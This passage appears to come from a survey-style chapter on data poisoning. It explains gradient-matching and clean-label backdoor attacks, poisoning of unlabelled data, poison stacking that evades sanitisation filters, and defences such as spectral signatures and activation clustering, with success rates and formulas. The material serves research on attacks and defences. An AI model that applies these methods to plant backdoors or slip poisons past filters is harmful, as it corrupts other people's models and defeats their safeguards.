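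Gradient matching, the method that Geiping and colleagues introduced in *Witches' Brew*, is much cheaper. A gradient is the direction in parameter space in which a loss rises fastest, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. If the attacker could put the knife photograph into the training set with the false label, it would contribute a gradient $g_t$. The honest labelling rules that out. The attacker instead alters correctly labelled pictures until their combined gradient $g_p$ points in nearly the same direction, by minimising

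$$1-\frac{g_t\cdot g_p}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_p\|}.$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so the expression is zero when they point the same way. After one small training step of size $\alpha$ along $-g_p$, the target's loss under the false label changes by roughly $-\alpha\,g_t\cdot g_p$. This loss falls when the angle is less than 90 degrees, so a developer who fits the true labels on the poisons also makes the model more likely to give the knife the false label.

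The clean pictures work against the attack throughout training. Geiping and colleagues prove that if the overall training gradient stays aligned with the attacker's gradient for almost the whole run, and the steps are small enough, training approaches a point where the attacker's loss levels off. But the attacker aligns the gradients for only one set of parameters, so the proof cannot guarantee success. The evidence that the alignment lasts comes from measuring it in a poisoned network, where it stayed positive on average in every pass through the data, and in a clean one, where it was mostly negative.

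The method needs the pictures to be poisoned and one trained network, which the attacker can download. Poisoning ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, took less than four hours on a graphics processor. Geiping and colleagues estimate that the look-ahead method would have taken over 500 days. The attack succeeded in 80% of trials against a network trained from scratch, with 0.05% of ImageNet poisoned and no pixel shifted by more than 8 steps out of 255.

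Random crops and flips cut the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 32.5%, but it rose to 91.25% once the attacker simulated the same crops and flips while making the poisons. Google's service was harder to attack. The attacker's label was among the model's top five predictions in all five runs, but it came first in only one.

### Backdoors with honest labels

The crude way to plant a backdoor is to put a sticker on pictures of weapons and label them "kitchen tool". If the labels must be correct, the attacker can only put the sticker on pictures of real kitchen tools. A network can recognise a spatula without the sticker, so it is unlikely to learn to rely on it.

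*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner et al., 2019) dealt with this by making the object harder to recognise. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) explains that the attacker first alters the pictures slightly so that their features point towards other classes, and then adds the trigger. This makes the trigger an easier clue to the label than the object. The trained model may then classify a weapon with the sticker as a kitchen tool.

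Someone who looks through the training set could still notice that many spatulas have the same sticker. The hidden-trigger backdoor, a method by Saha and colleagues, avoids this with a form of feature collision. The attacker alters pictures of kitchen tools until their feature representations are close to those of weapons with the sticker. The sticker itself does not appear in the training set, and the attacker first shows it when the system is running. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* describes a similar attack on text, in which the poisoned sentences contain none of the trigger's words.

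Apart from needing more poisons, these attacks succeed less often than backdoors with false labels, according to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024).

### The attacks under equal conditions

The success rates so far come from experiments designed by the attacks' inventors, who used different networks, datasets and limits on how much a pixel's value could change. Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated four attacks in settings close to the originals, then changed one condition at a time. Each success rate below is the percentage of 100 trials in which the attack succeeded.

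| Condition | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor (Turner) | Hidden-trigger backdoor (Saha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the original | 92 | 88 | 86 | 69 |
| Ordinary optimisation and augmentation | 51 | 19 or 12 | 1 | 11 |
| A common modern network, ResNet-18 | 4 | 88 | 80 | 18 |
| No pixel moves more than 8 steps | 7 | 80 | 10 | 59 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning on different data | 16 | 100 | 2 | 25 |
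| Victim uses another architecture | 4 | 16 | 86 | 2 |

"Ordinary optimisation" means stochastic gradient descent, the most common way to train image networks, and "augmentation" means random crops and flips. The paper's main text gives 19% for the convex polytope attack under those conditions, but its appendix gives 12%. Two entries in the table repeat the original figure because the convex polytope attack already used a ResNet-18, and Turner and colleagues' attack already used different networks for making and testing the poisons.

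Every attack lost most of its success under at least one realistic condition, though not all under the same one. The convex polytope attack even improved when pretraining and fine-tuning used different data. The size of the dataset had opposite effects on different attacks, so a single test could not have shown which attack was strongest. With 1% of the data poisoned throughout, the convex polytope attack's success rate fell from 100% with 500 training pictures to 26% with 50,000, while that of Turner and colleagues' backdoor rose from 6% to 92%.

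Schwarzschild and colleagues also built a common benchmark. It picks targets and base pictures at random, limits pixel changes to 8 steps and uses standard training methods. In the transfer test, with 25 poisons among 2,500 pictures, the victim retrains only the last layer of a network. In the other, with 500 among 50,000, the victim trains from scratch. The benchmark adds two newer attacks, gradient matching and Bullseye Polytope, a refinement of the convex polytope attack. These are the success rates on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

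| Attack | Transfer, network known | Transfer, network unknown | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22 | 7 | 1.3 |
| Convex polytope | 33 | 7 | 0.7 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 |
| Gradient matching (Witches' Brew) | not tested | not tested | 26 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5 | 6.5 | 1 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10 | 9.5 | 2.7 |

Against an unknown network, every attack tested failed more than 90% of the time. For someone in the seller's position, this result matters more than the 92% in the first table. When the model was trained from scratch, only gradient matching had much success. It succeeded in 26% of trials overall, but the rate ranged from 45% on the architecture that the attacker had used to 25% on a second and 8% on a third.

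On TinyImageNet, which has more categories, gradient matching succeeded in 32% of trials against models trained from scratch, and Bullseye Polytope in 44%. Each attack had only 25 trials, so their ranking could easily be wrong.

Some of the early success also came from pictures that were visibly distorted. Schwarzschild and colleagues show a cat made unrecognisable by feature collision and a plane covered in heavy noise by the convex polytope attack. The original feature collision attack discouraged large pixel changes but set no limit on them, and the convex polytope attack allowed changes of about 25 steps. If the marketplace's staff cannot tell what a picture shows, they may discard it or give it a different label from the one the attack needs. The distortion matters less if software assigns the labels and nobody looks at the pictures. When the researchers limited feature collision to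 changes of 8 steps, its success rate fell to 7%, so careful labellers are a serious obstacle to it.

The poison budget may also be larger than a real attacker could achieve. In the transfer test each class has 250 pictures, so 25 poisons from one class make up a tenth of it. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 categories and found that the most common source for each category supplied between 5 and 14 of the first 100 results. An attacker could partly get around this limit by spreading poisons over several classes. *MetaPoison* tested this with a 10% budget split evenly over ten classes, and the model gave the attacker's chosen answer in 40% to 50% of trials.

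### What stronger attacks have added

The benchmark covers attacks from 2018 to 2020, and better methods or bigger budgets have since produced higher success rates than several of its low figures. Geiping and colleagues reran gradient matching on it, using poisons built against six surrogate models, two of each architecture in the test. The average success rate against models trained from scratch was 40.67%, and the rate on the previously most resistant architecture rose from 8% to 35%. The result is only partly black-box, because the attacker's surrogates included every architecture the victim might use.

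The limit on pixel changes matters as much as the choice of surrogates. When pixels could shift by up to 16 steps, Geiping and colleagues' attack succeeded in 90% of trials on a ResNet-18. That is about twice its rate on the same architecture in the benchmark, which allows only 8 steps. The benchmark's 26% is therefore not the attack's maximum success rate.

Even feature collision, the oldest attack, improves with more poisons and surrogates. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' transfer test, feature collision against several surrogates succeeded 69% of the time on networks the attacker did not know when the budget rose from 25 poisons to 250. This shows that not knowing the network is no fundamental barrier, but 250 pictures is an entire class in that test, so the attacker had to supply every example of it.

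Backdoors have also become easier to plant. *Narcissus* (2022) argues that earlier clean-label backdoors depended on knowing the entire training set, which an outsider rarely does. Its attack needs only representative examples of the class the attacker wants the model to output, and the seller could collect pictures of kitchen tools from any shop's website. The paper reports planting a backdoor with poisons that made up 0.5% of that class and 0.05% of the training set, which would be 25 pictures in a set of 50,000. Accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed about the same.

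### Pictures that nobody labels

Honest labellers are the main obstacle to all of these attacks. Semi-supervised learning largely removes this obstacle because the model predicts most of the labels itself. Carlini (2021) showed in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* how an outsider can manipulate those predictions.

Suppose the staff have labelled a kitchen tool at 2.0 on the number line and a weapon at 4.2. If the seller posts only the knife photograph, at 3.7 and with no label, the model will probably predict "weapon", because the labelled weapon is closer. So the seller also posts a chain of unlabelled pictures at 2.3, 2.6, 2.9 and so on up to the knife. The first is very close to the labelled kitchen tool, so the model predicts "kitchen tool". Training on that prediction makes the same one more likely for the next picture, and this repeats along the chain until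 the model predicts "kitchen tool" for the knife too.

Carlini's simplest chain blends two pictures pixel by pixel. If $x'$ is a labelled picture from the class that the attacker wants and $x^*$ is the target, each link is

$$x_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,x'+\alpha\,x^*,\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1.$$

In one training run, the model had learned the labelled end of the chain after ten passes through the data. By about the eightieth pass, it had begun to give the target the false label.

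The attack succeeded in 67% of trials when 0.1% of the unlabelled data was poisoned and in 91% when 0.5% was, across three image datasets and the three most accurate training methods of the time. Carlini compares this with clean-label attacks on labelled data, which typically needed to poison 1% of the data. Each combination had only eight trials, because a single run could take 20 hours or more on a graphics processor. In a larger experiment with 1,600 shortened runs, 51% of attacks succeeded. Success varied with the answer the attacker wanted the model to give, from 25% for "horse" to 85% for "bird" and "cat". Carlini found no explanation for why some pictures were easier to attack.

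The basic version assumes that the attacker knows one picture in the labelled set. Without that knowledge, about half of the attacks succeeded when the budget rose to 1%. The rest all still made the model mislabel the target, which might be enough for a seller who only needs to avoid the label "weapon".

Blended pictures look strange, so a person could quickly throw them out without labelling anything. Carlini also made chains with a generative network, which produces more natural pictures between the two ends. With 1% of the data poisoned, 9 out of 10 of these attacks worked. A developer could have people check every unlabelled picture more carefully, but developers use unlabelled data to avoid that kind of work.

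More accurate training methods were easier to attack. Under the same conditions, the attack succeeded in over 80% of trials against the three best methods but rarely against four older ones, whose accuracies were roughly 60%. When Carlini deliberately weakened the best methods, the attack worked less well on them. He suspects that a better method learns more from the unlabelled data, including the attacker's part, and that progress in training will therefore make the problem worse. Seven methods are a small sample, and he acknowledges that he may have unintentionally fitted the attack to the newer ones, though he thinks this unlikely.

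Labelling more pictures sometimes makes the attack less likely to succeed. When the number of labelled CIFAR-10 pictures rose from 40 to 4,000, the attack's success against one training method fell from five trials in eight to one in eight. Against the most accurate method, it stayed at seven in eight.

Later attacks extended this approach to backdoors and to pretraining. *The Perils of Learning from Unlabeled Data* describes a backdoor that an attacker can plant through unlabelled pictures without knowing anything about how the victim trains the model. *PoisonedEncoder* (2022) poisons the unlabelled pictures used to train an encoder, a network that produces feature representations for other people's classifiers. Classifiers built on the encoder for several tasks can then misclassify inputs that the attacker chose, even if their developers never see the poisoned pictures.

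## Why did removing anomalous data fail as a defence?

The marketplace has the knife seller's pictures in its dataset, so it could try to find the poisons and delete them before training. Checking every example by hand would take too long, so software does most of the checking. It scores each example by how unusual it is, and the developer discards those with the highest scores. This is the most common form of data sanitisation.

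Removing anomalous data is a reasonable idea. A few poisoned examples that closely resemble the clean data will barely change the trained model, so an attacker who adds only a few has to make them different to have an effect, and they should then stand out.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2021) tested this defence and found that it often fails. The paper, first released in 2018 as *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, studies indiscriminate attacks, mostly on models that sort text into two classes, such as spam and legitimate email. The attacker adds poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean data. The defender then removes the most unusual 5% of each class and trains on the rest.

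With 1,000 clean emails and 30 poisons, the defender removes about 50 of the 1,030. If the poisons had the highest scores, the defender would remove all 30 and lose only about 20 clean ones.

### Five ways to measure "unusual"

The models in these experiments are linear. Each email is a list $x$ of word counts, and the model computes a score $\theta\cdot x$. Suppose a positive score means "spam" and a negative one "legitimate", and let $y$ be $1$ for spam and $-1$ for legitimate mail. The loss is then

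$$\ell(\theta;x,y)=\max(0,\;1-y\,\theta\cdot x),$$

which is zero once the score has the right sign and is at least 1 in size. Training minimises the average loss plus a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ that keeps the parameters small. Adding such a penalty is called regularisation.

Koh and colleagues tested five rules. In the table, $\mu_y$ is the centroid (average) of the examples in class $y$, and $\hat\theta$ is a model trained on all the data before filtering. The columns of $V$ are the few directions that account for most of the variation in the data, found by singular-value decomposition.

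| Rule | Score of an example $(x,y)$ | Which examples score high |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to centroid | $\lVert x-\mu_y\rVert$ | Those far from the average of their class |
| Slab | $\lvert(\mu_{+}-\mu_{-})\cdot(x-\mu_y)\rvert$ | Those far from that average along the line between the two centroids |
| Training loss | $\ell(\hat\theta;x,y)$ | Those that the unfiltered model fits badly |
| Singular-value decomposition | $\lVert x-VV^{\top}x\rVert$ | Those with a large part outside the main directions |
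| Nearest neighbours | Distance from $x$ to its fifth-nearest neighbour | Isolated ones |

The first two rules weigh words differently. Distance to the centroid counts differences in all words equally, even words that have nothing to do with spam. The slab rule, from *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017), counts only differences along the direction that separates the average spam email from the average legitimate one.

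The defender has no separate clean data, so every centroid, direction, neighbour and trained model in the table comes from a dataset that already contains the poisons.

Koh and colleagues report that common sanitisation filters like these defeated every earlier attack they tried. Most of those attacks kept to a budget and produced valid inputs, such as emails with whole-number word counts, but were not designed to evade filters.

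### Stacking the poisons

The earlier example has 1,000 clean emails, 500 in each class, and 30 poisons. The nearest-neighbour rule scores each email by the distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour and removes those with high scores, so it catches poisons scattered across empty regions. But the attacker can instead place 15 identical poisons at one spot and 15 at another. Each poison then has 14 others at distance zero, which gives it the lowest possible score. The rule keeps all 30 poisons and removes clean emails that happen to have few close neighbours.

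The defender could instead use the fifteenth-nearest neighbour, which in this example is outside the poison's own stack. But that rule would also give high scores to any isolated group of 15 or fewer honest emails. The stacks also grow with the dataset. With 10,000 clean emails, a 3% budget allows two stacks of 150.

Stacking also helps against two of the other rules. Singular-value decomposition finds the directions in which the data has a large total squared length. If a poison has length $a$ in a direction that no clean email uses, 15 copies contribute $15a^2$ in that direction, while 15 poisons pointing in 15 different directions contribute only $a^2$ in each. The stack's direction is therefore more likely to become one of the "main directions", which lowers the stack's score. For the training-loss rule, 15 copies with a loss of 3 each add 45 to the total. Any parameter change that fits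 one copy fits all of them, so the unfiltered model is more likely to fit them well.

Koh and colleagues prove that stacking poisons need not make them less harmful in two-class linear models like this one. If an attacker can produce certain parameters using many different poisons within a fixed set of permitted positions, the attacker can produce the same parameters using the same number of poisons or fewer, stacked at only two positions, one for each class.

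The reason is easy to see with the loss above. A poison that the model has not fully fitted contributes the gradient $-yx$. Fifteen such poisons with the same label contribute

$$-y\,(x_1+\dots+x_{15})=-15\,y\,\bar{x},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is their average. Fifteen copies of $\bar{x}$ contribute exactly the same, so training can end at the same parameters. The argument needs $\bar{x}$ to be a permitted position. It is if the permitted set is convex, which means that it contains the average of any points inside it. The set of points within a given distance of a centroid is convex, and so is a slab.

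A defender could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can add a little noise to each copy while keeping the copies close together. More classes require more spots. Ten classes require 90, one for each ordered pair of different classes.

### Staying inside the filter

Stacking does not get poisons past the centroid rule. If 15 poisons are at distance $r$ from the centroid of a class of 500 emails, the centroid moves towards them by

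$$\frac{15}{515}\,r\approx 0.03\,r,$$

and each poison is still about $0.97r$ away from it. The slab rule depends on the same centroids, so a small stack barely changes it either.

But a filter that hardly moves is easy to predict. An attacker who has the clean data can calculate the centroids and the cutoff in advance, and the poisons will not change them much. The attacker can then look for the most damaging poisons among those that the filter will keep:

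$$\max_{D_p\subseteq\mathcal{F}} L_{\text{test}}\big(\hat\theta(D\cup D_p)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |D_p|=\epsilon|D|.$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of examples that the filter permits, $\epsilon$ is the poison budget as a fraction of the clean data, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the average loss on test emails. These are the familiar nested problems of attacker and developer, except that the attacker's examples must also pass the filter.

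Poisons that pass these filters can still do a lot of damage because text has so many dimensions. Suppose there are 10,000 word counts and an honest email typically differs from the centroid of its class by 1 in each, so its distance from the centroid is $\sqrt{10{,}000}=100$. A poison could match the centroid on 9,999 words and differ by 100 on the last one. It would be no farther from the centroid than an honest email, so the centroid rule wouldn't flag it. The slab rule limits movement in only one direction, so the attacker can move the poison in another.

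Word counts must be whole numbers, but the search for poisoned examples is easiest if it allows fractions and rounds them at random afterwards, so that 0.1 becomes 1 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. The expected count stays at 0.1, but the expected square rises from 0.01 to 0.1. Over thousands of words, that increase can push a poisoned example outside the permitted distance. Koh and colleagues therefore limit the expected squared distance after rounding. They also repeat each rounded example two or three times, because rounding every copy separately would scatter them.

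The calculation treats the filter as fixed, although the poisons move it slightly. Recalculating the filter during the search added only a few percentage points to the error on the spam data. The difference was larger with ten times the budget. On a task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s with 30% poison, an attack that treated the filter as fixed raised the error by 1.1 percentage points, while one that kept recalculating the filter raised it by 7.5.

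### Three ways to find the poisons

Koh and colleagues built three attacks that stack poisons while staying within the filters' limits. The attacks differ in how they handle the computationally demanding task of working out how the trained parameters depend on the poisons.

The influence attack moves the poisons a little at a time in the direction that most increases the test loss. To find that direction, it estimates how the trained parameters would change if a poison $\tilde{x}$ moved slightly. Up to a constant factor, the estimate is

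$$\frac{\partial\hat\theta}{\partial\tilde{x}}\approx -H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial^2\ell(\hat\theta;\tilde{x},\tilde{y})}{\partial\theta\,\partial\tilde{x}},$$

where $\tilde{y}$ is the poison's label and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. If a step takes a poison outside the permitted set, the attack moves it back to the nearest permitted position. Calculations with $H$ are slow when there are many parameters, and the search can get stuck at a position where no small move helps but a distant one would be better.

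The KKT attack starts from decoy parameters, which are the model parameters the attacker wants the developer's training to produce. Good decoys misclassify many test emails but fit the clean training data nearly as well as a model trained only on that data. If they fitted it badly, a few poisoned emails could not make training produce them. To find candidates, the attacker takes test emails that a model trained on clean data fits poorly, flips their labels, adds them to the clean data and trains on the result.

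The attacker then needs poisons that make the decoy parameters $\theta_d$ the best solution. At the best solution, the gradients from the clean data, the poisons and the regularisation penalty cancel out. With poisons at two spots, $x_+$ labelled spam and $x_-$ labelled legitimate, this means approximately

$$\epsilon_+x_+-\epsilon_-x_-=g+\lambda\theta_d.$$

Here $g$ is the average gradient on the clean data, and $\epsilon_+$ and $\epsilon_-$ are the sizes of the two stacks as fractions of the clean data. Once the attacker has chosen the decoy, everything on the right-hand side is known, so the attacker only has to find two permitted points that satisfy the equation or come as close as possible. KKT refers to the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard conditions for an optimum.

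With this shortcut, the KKT attack took 27 seconds to reach an error of 17% on the spam data, compared with 286 minutes for the influence attack.

The min-max attack simplifies the problem by replacing the test loss with the training loss, so the attacker tries to raise the same quantity that the developer tries to lower. The attack repeatedly finds the permitted example with the highest loss under the current parameters, adds it to the poisons and updates the parameters.

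An earlier version of this attack, by Steinhardt and colleagues, could choose poisons that no model could fit together with the clean data. The developer's model then fitted the clean data and had a high loss on the poisons, so the training-loss rule removed them. Koh and colleagues added a requirement that every poison have a low loss under the decoy parameters, which are those of the model the attacker wants. The poisons still have influence because their loss under the current model is high.

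The min-max attack is slower than the KKT attack but easier to use with many classes. In classifying the ten handwritten digits, with 3% poisoned data, it produced an error of 13.7% against the training-loss rule and 15.2% against the centroid rule.

### What 3% poison did

On the Enron spam data, 3% poison raised the error from 3% to 24%. On IMDB, where the model sorts film reviews into positive and negative, the error rose from 12% to 29%. Koh and colleagues tested all five rules separately, and these figures are for the one that kept the increase smallest. In the spam example, 30 poisoned emails among 1,000 training emails would cause about 210 extra mistakes in every 1,000 emails that arrive later.

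Those figures come from an attacker who knows the test emails. The three attacks also worked on Enron when the attacker had only the clean training data, though less well. The table gives the resulting error rates in per cent:

| Attack | Test emails known | Test emails unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | 18.3 | 10.9 |
| KKT | 22.6 | 16.5 |
| Min-max | 23.7 | 19.0 |

Removing the improvements one by one shows how much the attacks depended on evading the filters. An influence attack without stacking could not raise the error above 11% against the training-loss and singular-value rules, even though it stayed within the centroid and slab limits. The earlier min-max attack reached only 10.0% error against the training-loss rule, even with Koh and colleagues' improved method of rounding word counts.

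The attacks by Koh and colleagues worked less well on two tasks, telling handwritten 1s from 7s and telling dogs from fish. For both, Steinhardt and colleagues had already used the centroid and slab rules to prove limits on the damage. Removing outliers can therefore help on some datasets, and the results on text do not show that every filter is useless.

### Why low loss and stronger regularisation do not settle it

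The training-loss rule removes the 5% of the data that the model fits worst, on the assumption that poisons will fit badly because they teach the model something false. But the poisons also shape that model, so if an attack succeeds, its poisons fit the corrupted model well. If the rule misses all the poisons, the 5% it removes is all clean data, and may include examples that would have corrected the model.

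The training-loss rule was nevertheless the hardest to get past when the attacker guessed wrong about how the defender would train the model. In one test, Koh and colleagues kept the same poisons but had the defender go through the data only once, instead of training until the loss reached its minimum. In another, the defender used a different loss function. The training-loss rule greatly reduced the damage in both tests, while the attacks remained effective against the other four rules. An attacker can allow for such errors by choosing poisons with an even lower loss under the decoy parameters, but this leaves fewer poisons to choose from.

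Stronger regularisation, another possible defence, can cause the model to make more mistakes on clean emails. It limits how much any one example can change the parameters, but it also makes it harder for the model to fit both the poisons and the clean emails when they favour conflicting parameter changes.

Koh and colleagues varied the regularisation strength $\lambda$ from 0.009 to 0.9 while the attacker prepared for 0.09. With the centroid rule, the error generally rose as regularisation increased. At the weakest setting, the error fell below 10% under the influence attack but barely changed under the min-max attack, where it was still 22%. Stronger regularisation sometimes made the training-loss rule more effective, because the model changed enough that it again fitted some poisoned points badly.

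The relationship may differ in other settings. Koh and colleagues point out that Demontis and colleagues (2019) found poisoning of image classifiers more effective when regularisation was weaker. Demontis and colleagues used no filters, and their training sets were much smaller relative to the number of input values, for example 500 pictures of handwritten digits. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that targeted attacks and backdoors were similarly sensitive to test conditions.

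### Would a clean reference set help?

Some of these problems arise because the defender computes the filter from poisoned data. If the defender has a small set of examples that the attacker could not have touched, they can build the filter from those instead.

This would remove the main benefit of stacking. Fifteen identical poisons would no longer count as one another's neighbours, because the rule would look for neighbours only among the trusted examples. But it would do little to strengthen the centroid and slab rules, because Koh and colleagues had already calculated those rules' limits from clean data and kept their poisons inside them.

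A strict enough cutoff can still make some attacks impossible. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) studies models that learn from examples one at a time, with filters built on clean data. Its attacker knows the filter but cannot change it, and wants to move the parameters from $\theta_0$ to $\theta^*$. In a linear model like the spam filter, training on a spam email moves the parameters in the direction $x$, and training on a legitimate one moves them in the direction $-x$. Suppose that

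$$\mu_+\cdot(\theta^*-\theta_0)<0\quad\text{and}\quad \mu_-\cdot(\theta_0-\theta^*)<0.$$

An average email of either class then moves the parameters away from the attacker's goal, $\theta^*$. If the filter allows only emails close enough to those averages, every allowed email also moves the parameters away from $\theta^*$, so the attacker cannot reach it with any number of poisoned emails.

The guarantee applies to only one $\theta^*$ and does not rule out other harmful parameters. A cutoff strict enough to provide it may also throw away a lot of honest data. Steinhardt and colleagues chose cutoffs that removed 30% of the data, while the later attacks were tested against cutoffs that removed 5%. For the marketplace, a strict filter might remove most pictures of unusual kitchen tools and leave the model worse at recognising them.

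### How much of this applies to the knife seller?

The attacker in these experiments is much stronger than the seller, because they know the clean training data, the test data and the training method, and choose both the inputs and labels of the poisoned examples. Koh and colleagues defend this as a way to design for the worst case, so the 24% error is not an estimate of what an outsider could do.

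The biggest difference is that the seller does not control the labels. The seller can use only the part of $\mathcal{F}$ with honest labels, so the maximum damage is either the same or lower. Koh and colleagues did not measure the size of any reduction.

Koh and colleagues did test the opposite case, in which the attacker controls only the labels. The attacker copied examples from the test set, reversed their labels and added them to the training data. This did much less damage than the three main attacks, and they conclude that control over the inputs seems necessary for a strong attack when the defender uses these filters. The seller has that control, but we can't tell from this experiment whether it is enough without control over the labels.

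Honest labels also weaken the proof about stacking. Averaging two permitted word-count lists gives another list, but averaging 15 photographs of kitchen tools gives a blur that staff might not label "kitchen tool". The permitted set may therefore no longer be convex, so two stacks might not do everything that 30 different pictures could. But the seller can still post many nearly identical photographs of one vegetable peeler, and the nearest-neighbour rule would probably keep them.

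Koh and colleagues require their poisons to pass only automatic checks, so a person might find the emails strange or label them differently. In a clean-label attack, by contrast, a picture can look normal to a person and still be a statistical outlier. Staff would correctly label the seller's peeler from the earlier number line, but a centroid rule could remove it because it lies so far from the other kitchen tools. Human labellers and automatic filters together therefore restrict the seller more than either does alone.

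The models are also much simpler than the ones the marketplace would use. The proof about two stacks applies to linear models with two classes, and the KKT attack relies on the training problem having one best solution, which is not the case for deep networks. Developers can also filter data by a network's internal features, which changes what counts as unusual.

The seller's aim is easier to achieve in one respect, because the model has to mislabel only one photograph. Koh and colleagues note that an attacker can use the influence and KKT attacks for such a target without modification, but not the min-max attack, which assumes that the test data resembles the training data. Their experiments cover only indiscriminate attacks, but a targeted attack needs a smaller change to the model, which should make it easier to keep each poisoned example looking normal.

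The seller's ability to plan all the poisons together does carry over. A filter that looks for isolated mistakes works well against random errors, which rarely form a tight group or stop just short of a cutoff. An attacker can make poisons do both. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) says that attacks can easily break filters that assume poisons lie far from clean data. That claim is too broad if it means every dataset, but the assumption is unsafe against anyone who can guess roughly how the filter works.

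### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

The older attacks made the five rules look much better than they were. A developer who tested the training-loss rule only against the earlier min-max attack would have measured 10.0% error on the spam data and might have considered the defence a partial success. The improved version of the attack produced more than twice that error. A fair test needs an adaptive attack, which is one designed with knowledge of the defence.

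Some new defences have not been tested this way. *SAGE* (2026) describes a filter that starts with a small sample of training examples that someone has inspected and marked as clean or poisoned, then removes other examples that resemble the known poisons. *SAGE* identifies two ways to evade the filter, making the poisons less similar to the known ones or more similar to the clean ones, but leaves testing them to future work. It also makes no claim about an attacker who knows the inspected sample.

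That limit arises in practice because the defender usually inspects the sample after the attacker has planted the poisons. But the attacker could still make the poisons differ from one another without seeing the sample. Stacking would be a bad choice here, because a defender who found one poison would also find its copies. Combining this filter with the nearest-neighbour rule would make the attacker balance two opposing demands, though only an adaptive test could show how difficult that is.

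*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) did include adaptive tests. It proposes a defence for models that summarise text. The defence first filters out training examples according to their estimated influence on the model. With 10% of the data poisoned, the filter found 90.4% of the poisoned examples in the ordinary test, but only 73.8% when the attacker spread them evenly over the range of influence scores.

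A second check, which examines the finished model instead of the data, still flagged every poisoned model. The poisoned models' average score was 8.1, not far above the cutoff of 7.5. The same researchers designed the defence and the attacks on it, so an outsider with more time might find a way past both checks.

*Phantom Transfer* (2026), which studies an attack on language models, also reverses the usual advantage by telling some defenders exactly how the attack works and what it targets. It compares their filters with a control that deletes 10% of the data at random, which helps separate the benefit of finding poisoned data from the effect of having less data.

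## Do defences built for deep networks hold up?

Most of the filters that Koh and colleagues broke use raw inputs such as word counts. Raw inputs are even less useful with photographs, because two unpoisoned pictures of the same knife can differ in nearly every pixel. Filters for deep networks instead use feature representations, where pictures of the same kind tend to lie close together. The marketplace would train a network on everything it scraped, delete the pictures with suspicious features and train again. In their five stages, Wu and colleagues place this filtering before training, although the marketplace usually has to train a network once to get the features.

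### A direction that the poisons share

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, designed a filter for crude backdoors, in which the attacker puts a small mark on pictures of planes, say, and labels them "bird". Nothing about a plane suggests a bird, so the network learns to react strongly to the mark. Among all the pictures labelled "bird", the marked planes therefore lie off to one side in feature space, all in roughly the same direction. The filter looks for that direction:

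1. Train a network on the whole dataset.
2. For each label, take the feature representations of all its pictures and subtract their average.
3. Find the direction $v$ in which the results vary most, using singular-value decomposition.
4. Score each picture by $\big((\phi(x)-\bar\phi)\cdot v\big)^2$, where $\bar\phi$ is the average.
5. Remove the pictures with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisons expected, and retrain from scratch.

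Whether this works depends on how far apart the two groups are. Suppose poisons make up a share $\epsilon$ of the pictures with one label, their average lies at distance $\Delta$ from the clean average, and neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction. The gap between the groups adds $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)\Delta^2$ to the variance along the line that joins them. If that is large compared with $\sigma^2$, step 3 finds roughly that line. Tran and colleagues prove that some cutoff then puts less than a share $\epsilon$ of each group on the wrong side, provided that

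$$\Delta^2\ \ge\ \frac{6\sigma^2}{\epsilon}.$$

The condition requires the groups to be about $11\sigma$ apart with 5% poison and about $35\sigma$ apart with 0.5%. Fewer poisons are therefore harder to find, although the filter may still work when the condition fails.

In the experiments, adding 250 poisons to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000 pictures created a backdoor that worked on 74% to 99.8% of marked test pictures. After filtering and retraining, its success rate was usually within 1 percentage point of a clean network's. In the worst case, the filter missed 57 of the 250 poisons, but the success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%. The same filter failed when applied to raw pixels.

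All of these poisons had false labels, and Tran and colleagues attribute the strong signal to that. Clean-label poisons should therefore be harder to find. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the filter on correctly labelled poisons and specified which class to search. The filter could flag 135 pictures, more than the 100 that were poisons, but it found no poisons for most pairs of classes and almost half of them for one pair. Researchers have continued to develop the method, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) does so for models that process computer code.

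### Splitting each class in two

A backdoored network may give the same label to a stop sign with a sticker and an ordinary speed-limit sign, but for different reasons. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) look for that difference in the network's last hidden layer. They reduce each example's activations (the layer's outputs) to ten numbers, then split each class into two groups using k-means, a standard clustering method.

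K-means always produces two groups, even in a clean class, so the defender has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. Size is one clue, because clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, while poisons usually form a small group. The most reliable check was to train a new model without one of the groups and see how it classifies the pictures left out. If it classifies most of the pictures labelled "speed limit" in that group as stop signs, they are probably poisons.

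With 10% of the handwritten digits in MNIST poisoned, the clustering sorted 99.97% of examples correctly, compared with 58.6% when it used raw pixels. It made no mistakes on traffic signs or film reviews. These attacks were large, poisoning 10% to 33% of a class. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that poisoned and clean features separate less well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel in a CIFAR-10 picture.

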